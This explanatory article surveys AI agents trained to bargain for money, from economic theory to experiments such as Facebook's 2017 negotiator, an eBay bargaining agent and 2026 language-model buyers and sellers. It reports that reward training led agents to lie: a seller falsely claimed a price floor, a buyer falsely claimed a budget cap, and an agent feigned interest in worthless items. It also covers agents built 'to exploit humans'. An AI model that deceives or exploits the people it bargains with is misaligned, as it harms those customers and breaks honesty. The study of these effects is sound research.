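# AI agents that earn money by bargaining with human customers

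## What it means for an AI to earn money by bargaining

Some AI agents sell things and negotiate the price. A customer asks for a discount, the agent makes an offer, and if they agree, the customer pays whoever runs the agent. Researchers have built such agents in simulated markets, and firms have used some to sell to paying customers. Each agent's goal is measured in money, as revenue, profit or a bank balance. Most of the vocabulary comes from economists, who studied bargaining long before these agents existed.

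In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to sell retail goods to buyers simulated by other language models. In one run, the seller had a stroller caddy with a public list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75, which the buyers could not see. Three buyers opened with bids of $9.95, $10.45 and $9.28. The seller falsely told the buyer who bid $10.45 that it could not accept less than list price, and that buyer raised the bid to $18. The seller then quoted list price to the other two without success, and returned to the buyer at $18 with the same demand. That buyer, whose hidden budget was $38.37, offered $32.50, and the seller accepted, earning $13.75 above cost. Before training, the same model selling the same product talked to only one buyer and settled for $19.00, which was $0.25 above cost.

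### The agent and its market

In this literature, an agent is a program that observes its situation and chooses actions. The caddy seller observed the product, its own cost, the messages so far and the current bids. It could pick a buyer, write a message, and then either name a price, accept a bid or quit. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, and is usually a neural network.

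Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Liu and colleagues based the reward on the profit from each sale. This counts as a verifiable reward because a program can compute it from the agreed price, without anyone judging how well the seller behaved.

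*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Green and Plunkett, 2023) explains why bargaining is harder for a program to learn than chess. Chess has two players, and one wins exactly what the other loses. In such a game, a program that finds the best reply to a best-replying opponent has a strategy that holds up against anybody, so it can train by playing itself. In bargaining, a seller may face several buyers at once, and buyer and seller both gain if they agree and both get nothing if they don't. How good a move is then depends on the other party. Repeating the list price got $32.50 from a buyer that kept raising its bid, but the same policy would have earned nothing from a buyer that left at the second refusal.

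Multi-agent reinforcement learning covers situations like this, in which the outcome depends on several agents that may all adapt to one another. Markets fit this description partly because customers have private information, above all the most they would pay, which the seller has to infer from what they say and offer. Customers also learn from how the seller behaves. If a seller regularly gives a discount after the third complaint, for example, customers will soon learn to complain three times. Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, gives the example of insurance, where customers learn how to respond to prices, and their behaviour in turn shapes the data from which the insurer's model estimates risk.

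Customers retaliate with AI assistants of their own, and buyers and shops are already changing their behaviour in response to each other. *“AI砍价”火了！* (Chen Zhuoyu, November 2026), a report for the Chinese news site Zhejiang Online, describes shoppers who send AI assistants to haggle with online shops. One shopper got a floor washer for 1,899 yuan instead of 2,099, plus a gift. Another shopper's assistant found an e-reader at a third-party shop for 341 yuan less than the brand's own store charged, then used that price to bargain with the brand's store. The store's automated customer service did not lower its price. Merchants complained that repeated AI haggling tied up their service channels, and some said they could report it as harassment.

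*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes the opponent as a non-stationary part of the environment. An action that worked last month may not work this month, partly because the agent used it last month. Most experiments avoid this problem by keeping the other side's behavior fixed. Liu and colleagues used buyers that had already been trained to bargain, which made them fairly tough, but then froze them so that only the seller was learning. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the caddy seller never met a customer who had heard about it.

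### Three ways in for money

A money objective is any goal stated as revenue, profit or bank balance. Designers can use it as a reward, an instruction or a score, and what an experiment can establish depends a good deal on which they choose.

When money is the reward, it changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour. The caddy seller went through 72 rounds of such changes. It now tends to hold out for high prices without being asked, and a later user who wants a gentler seller has to work against the training. In those runs, the buyers' budgets were drawn at random and the profit was only a number in a training program. If a firm put the trained model to work, the firm would keep the money it earned.

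An operator can instead use the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts work, to tell it to run a shop at a profit. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the operator can rewrite the instruction in a minute. Anthropic did this in Project Vend, where its model Claude ran a small shop for office staff who paid real money. The takings belong to the operator. The model's behavior reflects how a general-purpose assistant interprets an instruction to make a profit, so it is weaker evidence of what profit-seeking itself would produce.

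When money is used as a score, it only measures how well a model bargains. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading language models and recorded how much of the available gain each one captured. The tournament did not change the models, and again there was no money for anyone to keep. A score nearly always comes with an instruction, because somebody has to tell the model what game it is playing. A score can also become a reward later. Bergemann and colleagues built their simulator for both scoring and training, and after the tournament they used it to train two smaller open models by reinforcement learning.

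The agent does not own the proceeds in any of the three. It bargains for a principal, the person or firm that takes the gains and, at least in theory, the losses. In practice, the principal may refuse to honor a deal that favors the customer. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer* (Hughes, 2026) reports on a car dealer that revoked its chatbot's buy-back offer to a customer because the offer was too good.

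### Revenue, profit and surplus

A seller's reservation price is the lowest price it will accept, and a buyer's is the highest price the buyer will pay. If the buyer's is higher than the seller's, any price in between leaves both better off than no deal. The surplus from the trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price determines how the two sides split it. The caddy was worth up to $38.37 to the buyer and cost the seller $18.75, so the surplus was $19.62. At $32.50, the seller got $13.75 of that and the buyer got $5.87. A different price would have changed the split but not the total, and the whole surplus would have been lost if the talks had failed.

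Revenue is what customers pay, and profit is revenue minus cost. Welfare is used here in a narrow sense, to mean the total surplus of buyers and seller together. CORE Econ's *Unit 8 Supply and demand*, an introductory textbook chapter, warns that the sum of monetary gains is a poor measure of overall benefit, and that an outcome can maximise it and still be unfair. The sum also omits anyone outside the trade. For one seller and a series of customers, it is good enough to show where their interests diverge.

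Suppose each item costs the seller $10, and customers value it at anything from $0 to $40, with every amount equally likely. The seller cannot tell customers apart and posts a single price p. A fraction (40 − p)/40 of customers will buy, so revenue per customer met is p(40 − p)/40. This peaks at a price of $20, where half the customers buy and the seller takes in $10 per customer met, of which $5 is profit. Profit per customer met is (p − 10)(40 − p)/40, which peaks at $25, midway between the cost and the highest value. At $25 fewer people buy and revenue drops to $9.375, but profit rises to $5.625 because the seller has fewer items to pay for.

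| Pricing rule | Share who buy | Revenue | Profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays $10 (cost) | 75% | $7.50 | $0 | $11.25 | $11.25 |
| Everyone pays $20 (most revenue) | 50% | $10.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Everyone pays $25 (most profit) | 37.5% | $9.375 | $5.625 | $2.8125 | $8.4375 |
| Each buyer pays their own limit | 75% | $18.75 | $11.25 | $0 | $11.25 |

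*All dollar amounts are averages per customer met.*

An agent that maximises revenue would therefore settle on the wrong price for its owner, though its customers would have no reason to complain. Revenue is a measurable proxy for the profit that the owner wants, but once goods cost something, the price that maximises revenue no longer maximises profit. The gap between profit and welfare is wider. Trading with every customer who values the item above its $10 cost would create an average gain of $11.25 per customer met. At the profit-maximising price of $25, the average gain is only $8.4375. Economists call the $2.8125 difference a deadweight loss. It arises because customers who value the item at between $10 and $25 leave without it, even though they would gladly pay more than it costs.

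### A price for each customer

The seller accepts that loss because it charges every customer the same price. To win a customer who would pay $18, it would also have to cut the price to $18 for the customer who would pay $38. Bargaining removes this constraint because each customer can pay a different price.

In the extreme case, a seller learns every buyer's limit exactly and charges it. The economics text *5.3 Price Discrimination* treats this as perfect price discrimination. Selling to one more customer no longer lowers the price anyone else pays, so the seller keeps selling down to the last customer who values the item above cost. The deadweight loss disappears and total surplus returns to the full $11.25, all of which goes to the seller. Profit is double what it was at the posted price of $25. Half of the increase comes from new trades, and the other half comes from charging existing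 customers more. New customers gain nothing either, because they pay exactly what the item is worth to them.

Customers therefore have a stake in how well an AI seller bargains. Total surplus is the same whether the seller reads people perfectly or sells at cost, but customers are better off by an average of $11.25 per customer met when it sells at cost. The revenue objective also fails here, though in a different way. A seller who knew every limit and maximised revenue would also sell to the person who values the item at $3, losing $7 on the sale. Revenue would rise from $18.75 to $20 per customer met, and profit would fall from $11.25 to $10.

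No seller knows the most that every customer would pay, but a haggling seller can get closer to charging it by lowering the price in steps. In their tournament, Bergemann and colleagues found that the effective strategies discriminated on price by opening high and coming down slowly. In the example, suppose the seller asks $30 first and drops to $20 for anyone who refuses. If customers take the first price they can afford, a quarter of them pay $30, another quarter pay $20, and profit is $7.50 per customer met, a third more than the best single price can earn. If customers learn what the seller does, they all wait for $20, and profit falls to $5, less than the seller would have made with a fixed price of $25. Whether a concession strategy pays therefore depends on how far customers have caught on, which a simulation can't show if its buyers don't learn.

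An agent may also know the other side's limit and fail to exploit it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had language models bargain over groceries in simulation, with copies of one model on both sides, and in some runs let only the seller see both limits. In those runs, the uninformed buyer got between 58 and 70 per cent of the surplus with all five off-the-shelf models in the study, although standard theory predicts that the informed side takes most of it. The uninformed side tended to open with an extreme offer, out of ignorance, while the informed side opened more softly and conceded more, as though any deal were enough. Newer models have since replaced these five, and this softness may not last. It looks like a habit of models trained to be agreeable, and rewarding profit in training pushes directly against such a habit.

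### When both sides keep a secret

In the example, the cost was known to be $10, so setting the price at $10 would have maximised total surplus. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that when neither side knows the other's limit, no voluntary scheme can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy.

The result assumes one seller with one item, and one buyer. Each knows their own value for the item and regards the other's as an independent random draw from a range in which any value is possible. The two ranges overlap, so a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. Both parties are risk neutral, meaning they care only about average gains, and either can stay away if they expect to lose. "Scheme" is used broadly to include sealed bids, alternating offers and free conversation, as long as each party plays the best strategy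 available against the other.

The reason is that getting both sides to be honest would take more money than trade produces. A buyer gains by pretending to value the item less, and a seller gains by pretending that it costs more. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* works through the case in which the buyer's and seller's limits are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range. For the buyer to tell the truth while every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the buyer has to receive, on average, the entire gain from trade. The same holds for the seller, so the scheme needs twice the gain that trade produces.

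Chatterjee and Samuelson had earlier analysed a simple game in which some mutually beneficial trades fail, and Myerson and Satterthwaite used it as their example. The buyer and seller name prices simultaneously, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value can each be anywhere from $0 to $40. In equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of their cost plus $10, and the buyer bids two thirds of their value plus $3.33. A seller with a cost of $10 then asks for $16.67. A buyer who values the item at $30 bids $23.33, and they trade at $20. A buyer who values it at $18 bids only $15.33, so there is no deal, although a trade would have given the two $8 to share. Trade happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $10.

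Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that for these ranges no other voluntary, unsubsidised scheme does better on average than this one, which secures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. They also considered a broker who maximises its own profit. That broker arranges a trade only when the gap is at least $20, and half of the possible gains are lost. A profit-seeking middleman therefore restricts trade more than the secrecy alone requires.

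The theorem has known limits. According to the textbook chapter, one buyer facing one seller is the worst case, and the loss per person shrinks towards zero as more traders join the market. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that the impossibility depends on how people value money, and that sufficiently risk-averse parties can trade efficiently despite their private information. The theorem also applies only when the buyer's and seller's ranges overlap. Miceli-Barone and colleagues always drew the buyer's limit from a range above the seller's, so a fixed price at the boundary between the ranges would have closed every deal. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why agents in that set-up sometimes fail to agree.

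The theorem also doesn't predict how language models will haggle, since it assumes that both parties play their best strategies, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that all of their off-the-shelf models strayed far from the game-theoretic solutions. Two agents that told each other the truth could complete every worthwhile trade, but a profit goal gives each of them a reason not to. The theorem no longer applies if an AI seller can work out the buyer's limit from the conversation, because the buyer then has no secret. Trades that would have been lost can go through, but the seller sets the price knowing exactly the most the buyer would pay.

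## Agents that learned to haggle from human bargaining data

People don't play the best strategies that the theorem assumes either. They accept early offers, split the difference and lose patience, and an agent that has learned about these habits from past negotiations can profit from them. Researchers built two well-known agents of this kind before large language models became dominant in the field, but neither dealt with paying customers. One, from Facebook's AI research lab in 2017, haggled in English over imaginary books and hats. The other, from 2022, haggled using only numbers in a simulation of eBay.

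### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues showed two players the same five to seven books, hats and balls and asked them to divide the items by exchanging messages. Each player had a private value for each type of item, and the full set was worth ten points to each player. Some items had value for both, so they could not both score ten. After ten turns they could give up, which left both with nothing. The game had no prices and used points instead of money.

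Lewis and colleagues collected examples by paying workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk 15 cents per dialogue to negotiate with each other, with a five-cent bonus for a perfect score. This produced 5,808 dialogues, about 80 per cent of which ended in agreement.

In the first of two training stages, a neural network learned to imitate the workers. It received one player's items and values, and learned to predict each word of the dialogue and then the final division. The resulting network wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly, compromising too readily. It had learned to predict what a person would probably say next, whether or not that person was bargaining well.

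The second stage was reinforcement learning. The agent held 4,086 simulated conversations with a frozen copy of the imitation network, and the reward was its points from the final division. For each word the agent had written, the training procedure calculated

R = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is the agent's score in that conversation, μ is its running average score, t is the word's position, T is the length of the conversation and γ is 0.95. If the score was above average, every word the agent had written became more likely in future, and if it was below average, less likely. Words near the end counted most. A word 20 places from the end had about 36 per cent of the weight of the last one.

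Lewis and colleagues froze the copy because the two networks drifted away from human language when both learned at once. Even with the copy frozen, the researchers added a round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning to keep the agent's English recognisable.

Some versions of the agent also planned ahead. Before sending a message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected score. The network generated the partner's replies in these simulations, so planning and training both relied on the same learned model of how people respond.

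### Winning against people without earning more

Lewis and colleagues then tested the agents on new divisions against the imitation network and Mechanical Turk workers. They told the workers that their opponents were human, and few seemed to realise that this was false.

| Agent | Points against imitation network (agent, partner) | Deals reached | Points against people (agent, person) | Deals reached |
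|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

*Points are averages out of ten, counting failed talks as zero.*

The agent with both additions averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal, against 6.2 for the imitation agent. But it reached so few deals that its overall average was 4.6, no better than the imitation agent's 4.7. It still outscored its human partners, who averaged 4.2, down from 5.8 with the imitation agent. The two sides' combined average fell from 10.5 points to 8.8. An owner who wanted to earn the most would have chosen the agent with planning alone, which averaged 5.2.

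The deals failed because the trained agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the imitation network, but many people preferred walking away with zero points to giving in to a stubborn opponent. The agent with both additions also began some messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest it did this because messages that open with those words usually come at the end of the human dialogues, and the partner rarely replies with more haggling.

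### Feigned interest

The same agent learned to feign interest in items that were worth nothing to it. In one dialogue, each of two hats was worth five points to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats, and the person agreed. The agent scored the maximum of ten points while appearing to give up four books, and the person scored six.

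Nobody had programmed this tactic. The reward depended only on the final division, so the agent lost nothing by feigning interest. If a partner was more likely to agree after a concession, training reinforced the words that made the concession possible. Planning also made deception more likely. Lewis and colleagues point out that a network trained on mostly honest dialogues would rate a deceptive message as unlikely, but that the same message could rank first by expected score. The caddy seller's lie about its lowest price in 2026 helped it earn reward in much the same way.

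Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous cases" of feigned interest but did not count them or check how often the imitation agent did the same. People also open by asking for more than they want, so the tactic may have come partly from the human dialogues rather than from the reward.

### Bargaining in a simulated eBay

In *The Science of the Deal* (2022), Etan Green and Barry Plunkett studied bargaining over prices, rather than points, in eBay's Best Offer listings. The seller posts a list price but invites lower offers, and a buyer can pay the list price or offer less. The seller can accept, decline or make a counter-offer, and the buyer then has the same choices. Each side can make at most three offers, and an offer expires after 48 hours.

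The data came from eBay. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) had described a dataset of more than 88 million Best Offer listings, over 25 million of which involved some bargaining. This was far more human haggling than Lewis and colleagues had, although it recorded offers rather than conversations.

An agent learning by trial and error needs millions of attempts. Green and Plunkett could not list millions of items on eBay or make millions of offers, as they later explained, so they trained a neural network on the records to behave like eBay's users. The network used a listing's features and the offers so far to predict when buyers would arrive, what they would offer and how sellers would respond. The agent then practised in this simulation, sometimes as a buyer and sometimes as a seller. It could bargain with millions of simulated people in a couple of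 days, and the only expense was computing time.

The agent based each move on the listing and the offers already made. Its training reward was its monetary payoff as a buyer or seller, but the customers were simulated and no money changed hands. The simulation let Green and Plunkett estimate how the agent would do against human traders without putting it on the live site.

This approach made the problem much simpler. *Optimal Bargaining on Ebay Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early summary of the project by Green and Plunkett, described the task as a Markov decision process, in which one agent acts and its surroundings respond according to fixed probabilities. Like the frozen buyers that the caddy seller faced, the simulated people could respond to the agent's offers but never learned from them.

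### What the agent did differently

The agent closed more deals than people did and got better prices, both as a seller and as a buyer. As a buyer, it made lower opening offers than people did and bargained for longer. As a seller, it rejected most first offers and was especially likely to reject generous ones.

Rejecting a generous offer sounds like a mistake, but the offer reveals something about the buyer. Suppose an item is listed at $55 and a buyer offers $50. A seller who accepts gets $50. If the seller declines, some fraction q of such buyers will pay the full $55, and otherwise the seller can expect some amount V from a later offer or another customer. Declining pays when

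q × 55 + (1 − q) × V > 50, or q > (50 − V)/(55 − V).

If V is $45, declining earns the seller more on average as long as more than half of these buyers go on to pay the list price. A generous offer suggests that this buyer is willing to pay more, which raises q, and that others will want the item, which raises V. If V is $48, only 29 per cent of buyers need to pay in full. According to *The Science of the Deal*, human sellers ignore both signals. Many simply accept the offer. In the published version of their eBay study, Backus and colleagues (2020) found that a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement.

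The buying agent's low opening offer probably also takes advantage of people's tendency to split the difference between offers, which Backus and colleagues found among eBay users. On the $55 item, a buyer who meets the seller halfway pays $45 after opening at $35, but only $40 after opening at $25, provided the seller doesn't reject the lower offer as an insult.

### Exploiting people or teaching them

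Green and Plunkett write that they trained the agent "to exploit humans". In game theory, exploiting an opponent means taking advantage of the ways they fall short of the best strategy. An agent that does this can earn more from ordinary people than one that plays cautiously.

They write that such an agent could be used to exploit people in real markets or to help people make better decisions. The second use is realistic because most of the agent's gains came from simple tactics that people can use without a neural network, such as turning down a generous first offer when selling and starting lower when buying. They call their outlook "optimistic, if somewhat dystopian", and expect reinforcement learning agents to make many economic decisions in the near future.

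Teaching one person the tactics works well, but it is less clear that everyone can benefit. Extra sales may leave both sides better off, but when a seller holds out for $55 instead of accepting $50, the additional $5 comes from the buyer. The advice for buyers also conflicts with the advice for sellers. Green and Plunkett trained each role against simulated people, so their results don't show what happens when a buyer who opens low and keeps haggling meets a seller who refuses most first offers. With only three offers each, more of those negotiations could fail.

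### What a fixed model of people leaves out

The simulation can also misrepresent how people already behave. eBay users could attach messages to their offers, but the dataset recorded only whether there was a message, not its text. If offers with polite messages tend to be accepted more often than offers with rude ones, the simulation can only treat the difference as chance.

On 23 May 2016, eBay's German site began to allow messages in Best Offer negotiations for website users, but not for buyers on the mobile app. In *Communication, Learning, and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared the two groups before and after the change. They estimated that messages made a sale eight percentage points more likely among people who used them, which meant 14 per cent fewer failed negotiations.

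Unusual offers cause another problem. An agent in training will sometimes try something like offering $0, and since people never do this on eBay, the simulation has no data for predicting the response. The agent might therefore learn that sellers accept such offers. Green and Plunkett avoided this by restricting the agent to offers that were common in the records. This kept the simulation more reliable, but the agent could only learn better ways to combine familiar human moves and could not discover offers that people had never thought to make.

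More data of the same kind would help with these errors, but it would not show how people would respond once agents like this were common. For the $55 item with V at $45, declining a $50 offer earns an average of $51 if 60 per cent of buyers pay the list price after a refusal. If buyers then learn that sellers refuse nearly every first offer, and only 30 per cent still pay in full, declining earns an average of $48 and the seller would do better to accept. The simulation misses this change because it keeps that share fixed however many offers the agent refuses. This is an example of what economists call the Lucas critique, that a pattern in past behaviour may disappear once somebody adopts a policy to take advantage of it.

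Experiments with artificial opponents suggest the same thing. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks against several kinds of programmed bargainer. The networks learned to exploit opponents that conceded on a fixed timetable, but reached fairer deals with opponents that responded to the networks' behaviour.

On eBay, sellers may adapt faster than buyers. The benefit of messaging grew for about four weeks after the German site began allowing messages. Backus and colleagues found that sellers' messages became more alike as they gained experience, while buyers' messages did not. About 60 per cent of buyers appeared in only one negotiation during the eight weeks they studied, compared with 34 per cent of sellers. Learning what to write is different from learning when to refuse an offer, but if the pattern carries over, a selling agent could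 exploit occasional buyers for a long time, while a buying agent would soon face sellers who recognised its tactics. Shoppers who use AI assistants to haggle could reduce the sellers' advantage, since an assistant can draw on far more negotiations than its user will ever have.

E-Commerce Times reported that eBay had changed its rules to ban unauthorised agents that buy on a user's behalf. One commentator in the article warned that autonomous bidding could make it nearly impossible for people to take part in auctions.

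## Language models trained with profit as the reward

Lewis and colleagues had to keep repairing their agent's English during training, and Green and Plunkett's agent used no words. A modern language model can already hold a conversation, so researchers can use reinforcement learning to train its bargaining directly.

Three papers from 2026 used money as the training reward. In April, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer to haggle with one seller (*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*). In July, Liu and colleagues trained the stroller-caddy seller, which divides its time between several buyers. In September, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a seller with several products to sell at once (*Learning to Sell*). The customers were language models, and nobody paid for anything.

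### Haggling as a decision process

Training requires a program that can run a negotiation and score it. For the April buyer, Liu and colleagues modeled the negotiation as a Markov decision process, as Green and Plunkett did with eBay. This means specifying what the buyer knows, what it can do, how the seller responds and what reward the buyer receives at the end.

The buyer knows its budget, the product's description and list price, and everything the two sides have said so far. It cannot see the seller's cost, and the seller cannot see the budget. On each turn, the buyer writes private reasoning, a short message to the seller and a formal action. The program deletes the reasoning before passing the rest on. In the formal action, the buyer offers a price, accepts or rejects the seller's price, or ends the talks. Only this action is binding, so the program can read off the agreed price without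 interpreting the messages.

The seller replied in the same format, and the buyer could send at most six messages. The seller was an ordinary language model that did not learn during training. Language models sometimes agree to sell at a loss by mistake, so the program blocked any reply that broke the seller's cost limit. Otherwise, the buyer could have earned rewards by confusing the seller.

The products came from a dataset of 930 Amazon listings with seller costs and buyer budgets. Liu and colleagues used 802 products for training and kept 128 for testing. The buyer and seller both started as copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion weights. The researchers later compared it with other models, some of which have more than twenty times as many weights.

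### The buyer's reward

If the two sides agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget and C is the seller's cost. One test product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70, a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. A price of $30 earns the buyer 26/32.76, or 0.79. The reward would be 1 at the seller's cost and 0 at the buyer's full budget. The buyer also receives 0 if the talks end without a deal, and −1 if it offers more than its budget or breaks the message format.

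Sometimes the buyer's budget is lower than the seller's cost, so no price suits both sides. The seller cannot go below its cost and the reward cannot go below −1, so every possible deal then earns the buyer −1, and the buyer does best by walking away.

This formula measures the buyer's share of the surplus, which differs slightly from the money the buyer saves. A buyer that pays $5 less than its budget earns 0.5 when the surplus is $10, but only 0.05 when the surplus is $100. An owner trying to save the most money would count both savings equally. The reward is also the same for a deal at $56 as for no deal, although the seller would make $32.76 from the sale. A buyer trained on this reward has no reason to complete a trade that benefits only the seller.

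### Learning from groups of negotiations

Liu and colleagues trained the buyer with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method another team introduced in 2024 to improve mathematical reasoning.

1. The program picks 64 products, and the current buyer negotiates eight times over each, for a total of 512 negotiations. The model chooses its words partly at random, so the eight attempts differ.
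2. The program computes the reward r for each negotiation and compares it with the average for the same product. The usual formula for this relative score, called the advantage, is A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.
3. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights. Every word the buyer wrote in a negotiation with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every word from one with a negative advantage becomes less likely.
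4. The updated model starts again with another batch of products.

Suppose that two of the eight cologne negotiations end at $30, four end at $45 and two fail. The rewards are 0.79, 0.34 and 0, and the average over all eight negotiations is 0.37. The advantages are about +1.5 for the deals at $30, −0.1 for the deals at $45 and −1.3 for the failures. The buyer therefore becomes slightly less likely to repeat what it did in the $45 deals, even though each one saved it $11. As its average reward rises, it needs better deals to get a positive advantage.

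Lewis and colleagues compared each score with a running average over all conversations. Comparing attempts at the same product is fairer, because the buyer isn't rewarded for getting an easy product or penalized for getting an impossible one. It also needs no second network to predict the expected reward. But it gives a pointless sentence in a good negotiation the same credit as the offer that won the deal.

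GRPO usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Liu and colleagues set this penalty to zero, and their example transcripts are still in ordinary English after training.

### From high offers to hard bargaining

Training took 60 rounds, or about 30,000 negotiations, and Liu and colleagues divide it into four phases. The untrained model tended to open close to its budget. In the first 12 rounds, lower opening offers brought higher rewards, and the model's offers fell steeply. It also learned within a few rounds to stop bidding above its budget.

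Between rounds 12 and 20, the buyer's opening offers were so low that the seller kept refusing. Negotiations took longer, fewer ended in deals and the average reward stopped rising. Average reward is roughly the deal rate multiplied by the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals. If lower offers raise that share from 50 to 80 per cent but cut the deal rate from 90 to 55 per cent, the average reward falls from 0.45 to 0.44.

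From round 20 to round 30, the buyer made slightly higher opening offers and the deal rate recovered. After that its opening offers fell again, but this time the deal rate held at about 90 per cent, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the buyer's growing skill at persuasion.

Training changed how the buyer bargained for a cologne. The untrained buyer opened at $50. When the seller asked for $60, the buyer offered $56 and said this was its maximum budget. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was zero. The trained buyer opened at $10, saying its budget was tight, and the seller said it could not go below $30. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and the buyer offered $30 and claimed it could go no higher. The seller accepted, and the buyer's reward was 0.79.

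It is hard to tell how much of this was persuasion, because the trained buyer's offers changed as much as its words did. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that $30 was above its cost but also that the buyer had "capped their offer at $30", so the buyer's claim probably had some effect. Liu and colleagues did not test the trained buyer with its messages removed, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the offers alone.

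### How the buyer compared with larger models

Liu and colleagues then had the trained buyer and several general-purpose models bargain over the 128 test products, four times each.

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals reached | Buyer's share of surplus in deals | Bids above budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 84% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 44% | 0% |
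| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.342 | 91.2% | 37% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, thinking | 0.324 | 91.8% | 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | 24% | 10.4% |

The trained buyer and GPT-5.4 reached almost the same number of deals, so the trained buyer's lead came almost entirely out of the seller's share.

The comparison favours the trained buyer because it had practised against this seller for 60 rounds. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, its reward fell to 0.408 and its deal rate to 75 per cent. It still did better than GPT-5.4 as the buyer, which closed 91 per cent of deals with the same seller but earned only 0.182. The tactics carried over to an unfamiliar model but were worth about half as much.

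Liu and colleagues also gave the original seller three difficult personalities. The trained buyer's reward was 0.695 against a seller that begged for a higher price. Against one that insulted and threatened it, the reward was 0.499, compared with at most 0.227 for GPT-5.4. Against one told to refuse almost everything, the trained buyer's reward was 0.117, but it still closed 40 per cent of deals, compared with 7 per cent for GPT-5.4.

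### One seller and three buyers

The caddy seller had a different problem, which was deciding which buyers to talk to. In the July experiment, Liu and colleagues gave it three buyers and seven messages, at most three per buyer. No buyer could see the seller's other conversations. The buyers were frozen copies of the trained April buyer. Liu and colleagues call this a partially observable decision process, meaning that what happens depends partly on facts the agent cannot see, here the buyers' budgets.

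The seller's reward for a sale was its profit as a fraction of the profit at list price, (P − C) / (L − C), where P is the sale price, C is the seller's cost and L is the list price. The reward was capped at 1, so charging more than the list price brought no extra reward. The reward was 0 if there was no sale and −1 if the seller named a price below cost or broke the format.

The program always drew one budget from 40 to 55 per cent of list price, one from 65 to 80 per cent and one from 100 to 115 per cent. For the caddy, which cost $18.75 and had a list price of $34.99, the middle buyer could pay at most about $28, for a reward of 0.57, while the richest could pay full price, for a reward of 1. Opening bids did little to show which buyer was richest, because the program set them all at 25 to 30 per cent of list price.

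The untrained seller approached the buyer whose opening bid was highest, at $10.50, and asked for $22. The buyer offered $18. The seller replied that its minimum was $20. The buyer then offered $19 and the seller accepted, earning a reward of 0.015. The seller had used only three messages and had never approached another buyer, who had a budget of $40.11.

The trained seller quoted the list price to every buyer, and their replies indicated who could pay more. The buyers with budgets of $17.64 and $25.83 barely raised their offers, while the buyer with a budget of $38.37 went up sharply to $18. The seller eventually sold to that buyer for $32.50, earning a reward of 0.847.

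The two runs are not perfectly comparable, because the program drew new budgets for each. Both sellers began with the buyer who made the highest opening bid, who happened to have the largest budget in the trained run and the middle budget in the untrained run. Across all the test negotiations, though, the trained seller made 99.5 per cent of its sales to the richest buyer, compared with 57 per cent for the untrained seller.

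Quoting list price is a good way to find the richest buyer in this market, because only that buyer could ever afford it, whereas the middle buyer could also afford the $22 that the untrained seller asked for. One buyer could always afford list price, so a fixed-price shop would have earned the maximum reward of 1 every time if that buyer had simply paid. The trained seller averaged 0.580. Its strategy suits the market that the researchers designed, but a real seller has no guarantee that any of its current customers can pay full price.

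Training used CISPO, a variant of GRPO, again with eight negotiations per product. The seller learned its skills in a different order from the buyer. In the first 12 steps, it learned not to sell below cost. By step 30, it was closing more deals, but still at prices close to cost. After that, it simultaneously learned to charge more and to find the richest buyer.

### When the market changes

GPT-5.1, the strongest general-purpose seller in the July comparison, earned only 0.123. It contacted nearly all the buyers but made only 38 per cent of its sales to the richest ones, so its difficulty was in interpreting buyers' replies.

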